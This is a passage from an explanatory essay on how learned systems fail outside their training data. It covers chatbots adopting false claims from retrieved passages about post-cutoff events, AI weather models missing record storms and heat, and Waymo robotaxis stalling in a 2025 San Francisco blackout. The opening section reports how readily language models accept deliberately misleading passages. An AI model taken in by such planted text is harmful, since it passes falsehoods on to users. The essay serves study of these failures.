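where the odds are those of the passage's claim being true, and r is how much more likely such a passage is to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose r is 20. A reader who is 99% sure that the answer is Becerra gives Castro at most a 1% chance beforehand, and the passage raises this to about 17%. A reader who knows nothing about the appointment and considers ten candidates equally likely starts at 10% and ends at 69%. The same article persuades one reader and not the other, and both have reasoned correctly. Language models may not calculate like this, but the example shows that accepting the passage is not simply carelessness.

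Results within the older events support this explanation. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer on 33.1% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, compared with 76.4% of those it had not. The cutoff matters mainly because it moves most questions into the second group. GPT-5.1 knew the answer to 78% of the older questions and 4.6% of the later ones. If nothing else had changed, its adoption rate on later events would be

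0.046 × 33.1% + 0.954 × 76.4% ≈ 74%

Missing answers therefore account for about 32 of the 49 points by which the rate rose. The remaining 17 or so may come from missing background. A model that doesn't know who got a job in 2020 may still know who else was in the government at the time, which makes some false claims implausible. It lacks that background for 2026. Lai and Huang also note that the two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty, which could explain some of the gap.

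Telling the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy did not solve the problem. The prompt that did this also told the model to base its answer mainly on the passage. With it, GPT-5.1 adopted false answers on later events about as often as before, at 91.2%. On older events the rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, because the instruction gave the passage priority over what the model had learned in training. The checks covered relevance and consistency, and a well-written false passage can pass both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Lai and Huang tested only on later events, adopted fewer false answers with this prompt (60.9% instead of 71.6%), almost entirely because it abstained more. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

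Another prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to put its own knowledge first. On questions about older events where GPT-5.1 knew the answer, the warning cut its adoption rate from 33.1% to 12.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy on true passages. For later events, the researchers tested the warning only on o4-mini with the newest 902 questions, and the rate fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. The model had little knowledge of those events to rely on. A stronger preference for its own knowledge would also make it more likely to reject true reports, as Gemini 3 did.

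A model cannot use memory to check a passage about an event that happened after its training ended, so it has to rely on other evidence, such as who published the passage and whether independent sources agree. FutureBench gives the model a single passage with no named source, so it probably overstates how often a chatbot with good search results would accept a false report. Search results are least likely to include several independent accounts in the first hours after an event, or when only one local outlet has covered it.

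The false claim can also come from the user. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in their questions to make the premise false, models that had scored 88–96% scored between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time, even though it could search the web.

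## Weather models and record-breaking extremes

A language model cannot work out from old text who won a later election. But a weather model that has learned enough physics from ordinary storms might be able to forecast one stronger than any in its training data, because future storms obey the same physics. Climate scientists call such events gray swans, meaning they are physically possible but so rare that the historical record contains no example.

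### Predicting the next six hours

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, an archive produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make it, ECMWF combined decades of observations with a physics-based model and estimated the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI models, describes each state with 20 variables, including wind and pressure, at about a million grid points, or roughly 21 million numbers. In training, the network receives one archived state and predicts the state six hours later:

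x̂(t + 6 h) = M(x(t); θ)

Here x(t) is the state at time t, M is the network and θ its weights. The training targets come from the archive, so nobody has to label anything. Models that give a single forecast usually learn by minimising the average squared error.

To forecast further ahead, a model uses each prediction as its next input. A five-day forecast takes 20 of these steps. If every step underestimates a storm's strengthening by 1 hPa (a hectopascal, the usual unit of air pressure), the forecast is off by 20 hPa after five days.

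Conventional models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which apply equally to record and mild storms. Once trained, AI models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster and often more accurate on average.

### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower pressure at the centre. The researchers removed every sample from 1979–2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed roughly all storms of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the training data.

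A model might do worse because it had less data, so the researchers also trained a control version. Its training data left out a random quarter of the samples, with the same seasonal pattern, but kept all the strong storms. Two more versions each left out the strong storms from only one ocean basin. The researchers trained each version five times from different random weights, for a total of 25 models. Each model took about seven days to train on four graphics processors.

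They counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and tested the models on 20 such storms from 2018–2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| All strong tropical storms removed | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed from one basin | In between, often below 970 hPa in that basin |

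In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all the forecasts from the complete and control versions reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure never fell below 980 hPa within five days.

Across all 20 storms, the forecasts depended on how strong the storm was at the start. When the storm was still weak, the model trained without strong storms predicted its strengthening with some success for about a day, but then the predicted strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa. When the storm was already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues describe the model as reverting to what it had learned. This resembles the drift towards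 a default in the networks that Kang and colleagues studied, except that the default here was a moderate storm.

Nothing in the forecasts indicated a problem, and they hardly left the range of the training data. This model was as accurate as the others on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the gap. A detector that compared the starting state with the training data might have caught the forecasts that began with a strong storm. It would have had little to flag in those that began with a weak one, because only the later state was unfamiliar.

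Checking whether a forecast obeys the laws of physics would not have helped much either. In a real tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the wind and the pressure field approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. ERA5's storms obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's storms did not, whether or not its training data included strong ones. The version that forecast Category 5 storms well was no more consistent with this law than the version that failed.

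### Which storms count as similar

The reduced training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had left in storms outside the tropics, which often reach such pressures. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones. In the tropics, wind speed rises steeply as pressure falls, whereas at higher latitudes low pressure often occurs with light winds. The data lacked the combination of low pressure and tropical conditions, although each was common on its own.

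Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The versions trained without one basin's strong storms predicted strengthening for every storm they were tested on in that basin. On 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that basin's strong storms did about as well as the complete version. The western Pacific test is the harder of the two, because that basin accounts for about 51% of the strong storms that the researchers removed, compared with about 9% for the North Atlantic. As with CLIP, whose performance fell more when researchers removed a whole style than when they removed only close matches, the drop in performance depended on what similar training data remained.

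FourCastNet is an older model, and nobody has repeated the experiment on the leading ones, which cost far more to train. Sun and colleagues expect the same limitation in other models because nearly all of them learn by predicting the next state. This is reasonable for tropical cyclones but may not hold for heatwaves or other extremes they did not test.

### Dubai's rainfall

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. In the ECMWF article *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain in a day, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value for the same box from 1979 to 2021 was 33 mm.

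Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) followed up the storm experiment with *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, which examined how three AI models had handled this storm. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm of rain. FuXi, a Chinese model, got the timing right but forecast only about 25 mm. One day ahead, it forecast 44 mm.

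The researchers distinguish two ways a model could do this. It could extrapolate, learning from weaker storms around Dubai and continuing the pattern to a higher intensity. It could also learn from equally strong storms of the same type in other places, which they call translocation. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with up to 126 mm in 12 hours.

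Researchers fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data to test which explanation was right. They capped rainfall at 30 mm per 12 hours in all similar storms outside the Dubai area and left Dubai's own history unchanged. The new forecast for April 2024 was only slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly. Its overall accuracy across 72 test dates hardly changed.

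This is strong evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on data from other regions. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because capping the rainfall, unlike removing the heavy-rain examples, taught the model falsely that such storms never produce more than 30 mm. A model capable of extrapolating might have learned that false rule too.

Sun and colleagues also looked at five storms of the same type with 90–100 mm of rain in 12 hours. The training data contained even heavier cases, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30–60 mm. Smoothing partly explains this. If a model predicts a downpour in slightly the wrong place, a squared-error loss penalises it both where it predicted rain and where the rain fell, so the model learns to spread the rain out. An underestimate therefore does not always mean that an event is unfamiliar to the model.

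### Single forecasts of new records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted records worldwide rather than studying individual storms. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979–2017. Values in 2020 went beyond these extremes 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. Only about one in 1,100 of the 2020 temperature values was a heat record, so a model could get all the heat records wrong with little effect on its average score.

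Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast, FuXi and Huawei's Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all cases, the AI models generally had smaller errors, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. On record-breaking events, HRES did better for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, most clearly in the first few days. The AI models predicted too few records, and they underestimated records by more when the old record was broken by a wider margin. The pattern was the same in 2018. The researchers conclude that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

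The growing underestimate looks like proof of a cap, but even an ideal forecast would show it.

### How selecting extremes biases a test

A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, given everything anyone can know in advance, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with mean 38°C and standard deviation 2°C. The ideal single forecast is then 38°C. If the old record is 40°C, this forecast is at least 2 degrees too low on every day that breaks it. The average shortfall on days above a threshold c is

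2 × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − 38)/2

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

| Days selected | Share of such days | Average temperature | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 15.9% | 41.1°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 42°C | 2.3% | 42.7°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 44°C | 0.1% | 44.6°C | 6.6°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, even though the forecast is ideal and has no upper limit. The forecast also never predicts a record, although about one day in six breaks the record.

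HRES is affected less because it is a single simulation, not an average of possible outcomes. Suppose that on days when HRES forecasts 42°C, the actual temperature averages 40°C. A model trained on squared error with the same information would forecast 40°C. That is the better forecast over all such days, but HRES is closer on the days that reach 43°C. Scoring forecasts only on the days that turned out hottest therefore favours the forecast that does worse overall. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because such scoring rewards forecasters who exaggerate.

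Zhang and colleagues knew about the selection problem and ran a second test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES still had smaller errors. It also had a better trade-off between missed records and false alarms than the AI models. Selection therefore does not explain all their results.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, a 2026 paper on the same three AI models, instead recalibrated every forecast with the same statistical method before scoring it. After recalibration, the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did.

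### Ensembles

Producing many forecasts is a better way to handle uncertainty. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble runs the model 50 times from slightly different starting states, all consistent with the observations. If the record is 40°C and 15 of the 50 runs exceed it, the forecast probability of a new record is 30%. The spread among the runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is. A wide spread means that small unknown differences in today's weather have a large effect on the outcome.

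AI ensembles became practical because each run is so cheap. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model that generates a range of possible next states instead of their average. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for M members x₁, …, x_M and an actual value x is

CRPS = (1/M) Σⱼ |xⱼ − x| − (1/(2M(M − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼ − xₖ|

The first term penalises distance from the truth and the second rewards spread. If three members forecast 38, 40 and 42°C and the actual temperature is 41°C, the score is 1.67 − 1.33 = 0.33. Three members that all forecast 38°C score 3. But if the actual temperature is 38°C, the identical members score 0 and the spread-out members score 0.67, so spread helps only when the outcome is uncertain.

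*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, on all land areas in 2022. It also included the physics ensemble after a standard statistical correction, because weather services rarely publish raw output. The last column of the table uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none).

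| Ensemble | Heat records above every member | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

London's temperature on 19 July 2022 was higher than any member of the raw physics ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead. WeatherGen still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

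Much of the physics ensemble's trouble came from its spread, which at short lead times was only 65–70% of what it should have been given the ensemble's errors. The statistical correction, which Wessel and colleagues fitted on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced its missed records to the level of the AI ensembles. The AI ensembles still had a clear lead in the Brier score, which also counts false alarms. The comparison therefore shows that the AI ensembles forecast heat better, but it does not directly test whether learning from data extrapolates better than physics.

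### Further beyond the record, and weaker results for wind

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble in the same year, at lead times of two to ten days. It used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. This score avoids the selection effect because it covers every day, including days when no record was broken.

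Two days ahead, the four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The researchers then moved the threshold further beyond the record. When it was past the record by twice the usual year-to-year variation in a place's monthly extremes, the two-day advantage for heat grew to 55–62%, whereas a cap on the AI forecasts would be expected to shrink it.

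But this last figure is weak evidence of how well the models forecast actual extremes, because only 28 heat cases went that far beyond the record and most of the improvement came from days without such heat. Measured against ERA5, the physics ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often, and the AI ensembles scored better largely because they avoided its false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. For cold, however, all four AI ensembles also did better than the physics ensemble on the extremes that occurred.

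Results for wind were less favourable. Three of the AI ensembles scored 16–19% better than the physics ensemble two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. At ten days and two units beyond the record, only one of the four AI ensembles still outscored the physics ensemble. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020, HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records than all three AI models, whichever dataset was used as the truth. Strong winds often occupy small areas, which smoothing affects most.

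### Which dataset is the truth?

For temperature, the choice of reference dataset could reverse the ranking. Nobody has measured the temperature at every grid point, so researchers compare forecasts with an estimate, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, and it comes from a newer model with a finer grid than ERA5's. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 were in both.

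In their main test, Zhang and colleagues graded the AI models against ERA5 and graded HRES against HRES-fc0. This is standard practice because it avoids penalizing a model for differences between the datasets. When Van Velthoven and colleagues graded all the single forecasts against ERA5, the three AI models beat HRES on heat and cold records two days ahead, but HRES did better when all the forecasts were graded against HRES-fc0.

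The ensemble results also depend on this choice. The figures from Wessel and colleagues in the table use HRES-fc0, on which Google DeepMind had fine-tuned the operational AI models. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, three of them trained on ERA5 alone. Against HRES-fc0, those three generally lost their lead at the record threshold but mostly regained it further out.

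Weather station measurements are a more independent check. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at three days ahead and by 19% at three and a half days, when most land areas are in daylight. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These results support the claim that AI ensembles are better at forecasting record heat. However, both kinds of forecast look worse in absolute terms when compared with station data, because 50–52% of station records were above every member of the AI ensembles and 62–63% were above every member of the physics ensemble. A grid cell covers a wide area, so its value often misses the peak at a single station.

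### Local and global novelty

These results are easier to reconcile with the storm experiment if we distinguish events that are new locally from events that are new globally. A record in the worldwide counts is new for one place in one calendar month. A warm January day can break the January record at a temperature the same place reaches every April, and 40°C in London is unprecedented there but common elsewhere. A model trained on data from the whole globe may therefore have plenty of useful examples. The storm experiment removed a kind of event from the entire tropics, so the model had nothing similar to learn from.

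Dubai had not seen a storm like this before, but other places had, and the AI models could forecast it. The same may be true of many heat records in 2022, though neither October study checked how many had close counterparts elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. Nobody has yet trained an AI ensemble on data with a whole class of extremes removed and then tested it on those extremes.

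*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) comes closest to such a test. Its generative model, StormGen, was trained on rainfall data that excluded the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey. For each excluded storm, the researchers gave the model the initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms learned from the remaining data. Many of the storms it generated were beyond the researchers' boundary for combined duration and peak intensity. However, the researchers had specified that the storm should be extreme, whereas a forecasting model must predict an extreme storm without that information.

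### When all the members agree

An ensemble's spread is a useful warning when the model can simulate the situation but the starting state is uncertain. It is less reliable when the training data has no example of what is about to happen, because every member has the same gap. For Hurricane Lee, Sun and colleagues ran the five models trained without strong storms from 51 starting states each, and in all 255 forecasts the storm weakened at first. They had scaled the differences between starting states down to a tenth of ECMWF's usual size, which narrowed the spread. But across the 20 storms, none of the 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest observed pressure. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

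Training on the CRPS makes the spread match the model's errors on past weather, but the match may not hold for events unlike any in the past. If every forecast in the ensemble makes the same mistake, their agreement can look like certainty, as it would if one chatbot gave the same wrong answer ten times. Adding other AI models may not help much. Zhang and colleagues found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they share training data. A physics-based forecast is more independent, so a large disagreement with it could be a warning sign even when the AI ensemble's spread is small.

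### The published evidence and the 2026 hurricane season

In their review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) found 73 peer-reviewed studies that compare AI and physics-based models on extremes. AI models mostly did better on temperature extremes within the historical range and on tropical cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tended to do better on cyclone intensity. Only a handful of the studies addressed record-breaking events, and in those, physics-based models generally did better.

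The review does not contradict the October results. It left out preprints, and almost all the studies of record-breaking weather it covers tested single forecasts from models trained on squared error. Messori and colleagues note that independent tests of AI ensembles are largely missing and mention conflicting results in work not yet peer-reviewed.

In one record event, in December 2022, a cold front crossed the High Plains of the United States and the temperature fell by more than 34°C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's timing and position better than the physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme drop in temperature across the front.

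The distinction between position and strength also matters for hurricanes. Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that by September 2026, Google DeepMind's model was ahead of all other publicly available guidance on storm tracks in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start.

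Forecasters now rely on the model, but these successes, though real, do not test it on gray swans. A storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare even when the storm is. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the model trained without strong storms predicted tracks about as well as the one trained on the full data. Isaias was a Category 2 storm at landfall, with many precedents in the training data.

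### Adding the missing storms

Developers sometimes give rare examples more weight in training, but this cannot help with a storm that is absent from the data. Sun and colleagues suggest using physics-based models to simulate stronger storms and adding these to the training set. A rare-event algorithm finds such storms efficiently by running many simulations, dropping those heading for ordinary weather and continuing from those heading for an extreme. A fast AI model could help pick which ones to continue. Researchers would still have to fit the simulated storms into realistic global weather, and the AI model would learn any errors in the simulations.

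Forecasters can also combine AI and physics-based models without retraining the AI model. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China that used Pangu-Weather's large-scale forecast to drive a detailed regional physics model. This combination gave useful predictions of 400 mm of rain 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when a conventional global model supplied the large-scale forecast.

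Both remedies need physics-based models, and so do the AI models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that physics-based systems produce the archives used to train AI models and, usually, the starting states for their forecasts. If those systems deteriorated, the AI forecasts would get worse too.

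## Robotaxis in a city-wide power cut

People decide how to act on a weather model's forecast, but a driverless car has to act on its own predictions. Whatever it does when those predictions are uncertain affects the traffic around it. On the evening of 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco forced hundreds of cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to act under this kind of uncertainty.

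### The evening of 20 December

The power cut began with a fire at a substation. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), it started at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no electricity. That was nearly a third of the city. Many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then goes in turn. In some cases, though, the car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits in place for the reply. The assistant only sends advice, and the car does the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

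This worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator that there was no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. At about 5:55 pm the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots. It had begun recalling some at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. Waymo attributes the surge in requests to the scale of the outage and the cars' caution. Unlit streets may also have made the signals harder to read, since the sun had set shortly before 5 pm.

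Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and one from the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but the figure counts stops, and many cars stopped more than once. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all 1,593 had happened at dark signals, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved a long wait.

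This obstructed the emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

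### One dark signal and a city full of them

Hodge and colleagues call the conditions that a system is designed for its operational design domain, and warn against assuming that its safety guarantees hold outside it. A dark traffic signal was inside Waymo's domain, since the cars had a rule for it and could request help from a person. The number of simultaneous requests was new, and no single car could detect it with its cameras.

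Waymo called the situation "a novel challenge", but Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". He told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble started. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said that this was not an edge case because "California loses power all the time".

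The critics have the stronger argument. Waymo could have estimated the overload without any data from a city-wide blackout, because it knew how many cars it had, how often they sent requests for help at dark signals and how many people could answer. By contrast, nobody could have trained a weather model on a storm that had never happened. Waymo's own explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), supports the critics. It describes the confirmation checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had been adequate in smaller outages and that Waymo was now "refining" to match its current scale.

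At first, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raised two other possibilities, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received or that the company might have had a poor system for deciding which request to answer first. Waymo's account points to a backlog, which is compatible with the second possibility. Outsiders had little to check that account against. At a hearing on 9 January, the company declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026), but it released the figure three weeks later.

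Waymo then added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and gave staff a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. The company's product director said cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

Both changes use information that a single car doesn't have. One unlit signal might be broken, hidden from view or misread by the car's software, but a hundred reports of unlit signals from neighbouring streets leave little doubt that the power is out. The typicality test for images also worked better on larger batches. It suits batches in which every input is unfamiliar, and a fleet in a blackout produces something close to that.

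The second change also removes a human check, and a four-way stop is the wrong rule at dark junctions where police officers are directing traffic, as they were at some that night. A car there has to follow the officer. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

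### How much of the driving is self-supervised

Recorded driving supplies its own training targets. A model can use the first few seconds of a recording to predict where each car and pedestrian will go next, and the rest of the recording shows where they went. In 2024, Waymo researchers described EMMA, an experimental model built on Google's Gemini that learns to plan a route this way. Its target is the path the recording car took, so nobody has to label it. They also trained EMMA on labelled tasks, such as locating objects.

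EMMA was a research model, and Waymo has not published a full account of how it trained the software in its cars. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the cars' behaviour at dark signals came from self-supervised learning, labelled examples or hand-written rules. This makes the blackout better evidence about warning and recovery in a system built around learned models than about any particular training objective.

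### Monitors for a machine that is already moving

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Robot researchers apply several kinds of monitor to policies, which are models that turn sensor readings into actions.

The simplest approach gives each camera image an anomaly score, such as its distance from familiar images in an encoder's representation. This needs no examples of failure, but it also flags harmless novelties, like a van with an unusual paint job.

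Another kind compares several policies that started from different random weights. If policy k proposes action aₖ and the average of the K proposals is ā, the disagreement is

D = (1/K) Σₖ ‖aₖ − ā‖²

Suppose three policies predict how many metres the car should advance in the next two seconds. If they propose 10.1, 10.0 and 9.9, their disagreement is about 0.007. If they propose 12, 6 and 0, so that one would cross the junction and another would stay still, their disagreement is 24. But the policies learned from the same recordings, so they can all make the same mistake, as the weather models did when they all forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken.

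A third kind of detector uses the policy's internal features, much like the signals for unknown names that researchers found inside language models. One example is SAFE, which Qiao Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for robot policies that follow instructions in words. It is trained on successful and failed attempts at tasks, and it converts the features into a single failure score. Gu and colleagues tested it on tasks that were absent from the detector's training. But it can only learn from recorded failures, and there are few of these from city-wide blackouts.

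Vision-language models, which interpret both images and text, can judge whether a scene makes sense or whether a robot is making progress on its task, but they may take seconds to reply. A car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in two seconds, so it also needs a faster monitor. Sentinel, which Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for robots that handle objects, combines a fast test of whether the robot's successive plans agree with a vision-language model that checks for robots consistently doing the wrong thing. Together, the two detected 18% more failures than either did alone.

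None of these monitors would have helped much on 20 December. The cars had already flagged uncertainty and sent requests for help, so another alarm from each car would only have lengthened the queue of requests.

### Where to set the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a monitor's alarm threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms, whatever the scores look like.

Suppose a developer has recordings of 99 successful runs. The monitor produces a score at every moment, and the developer keeps the highest score from each run, sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places among the others. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five, so

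P(false alarm) ≤ 5/100 = 5%

For n runs and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the value at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the runs' highest scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. Using each run's highest score makes α apply to the whole run. If the developer instead allowed a 5% false-alarm rate at each moment, a run with 100 independent moments would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

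The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of 99 runs, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. It also covers only false alarms, so a monitor that produces random scores would satisfy it while missing about 95% of failures. Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high. Waymo serves tens of thousands of trips a day in California, and 20,000 trips would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

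A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes new runs resemble the old ones. If the 99 runs took place on streets with working signals, the calculation doesn't apply to a blackout. The alarm rate could rise from 5% to nearly 100%, even among cars that would have crossed safely.

It would also rise for every car at once. If 800 cars each make one trip with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, about 40 cars will raise one. The chance of more than 60 doing so is about one in a thousand, so a company could sensibly employ enough people to handle 60. When the alarms share a cause, all 800 can arrive together, and the 5% figure doesn't reflect that risk.

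### Stop, pull over, ask or simplify

An alarm is only useful if the car has something better to do than carry on. The main options fail in different circumstances.

| Fallback | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Other vehicles need the lane or cannot stop in time |
| Pull over | Free space and enough perception to reach it | Traffic is solid or the kerb is full |
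| Ask a person | A connection and somebody free to answer | The network is down or many cars ask together |
| Use a simpler controller | A situation that fixed rules can handle | The rules don't fit, for example when an officer overrides them |

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for one car on a quiet street, but it can be hazardous when many cars stop in the road, as an outage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 showed. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that the outage affected at least 100 cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, and that many stopped in the middle of the road. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of stationary cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

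The cause is less certain. According to a column by 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. Baidu had not published an explanation by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed. If the column is right, the inputs from the road may have been ordinary and the failure was in the fallback. The column also describes a draft Chinese standard that would require cars to rely on their onboard systems when remote help fails.

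Smith objects to counting a pause in traffic as a safe state. Under the industry's usual scale, a level 4 car must reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. He says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for advice when a human driver would not pause.

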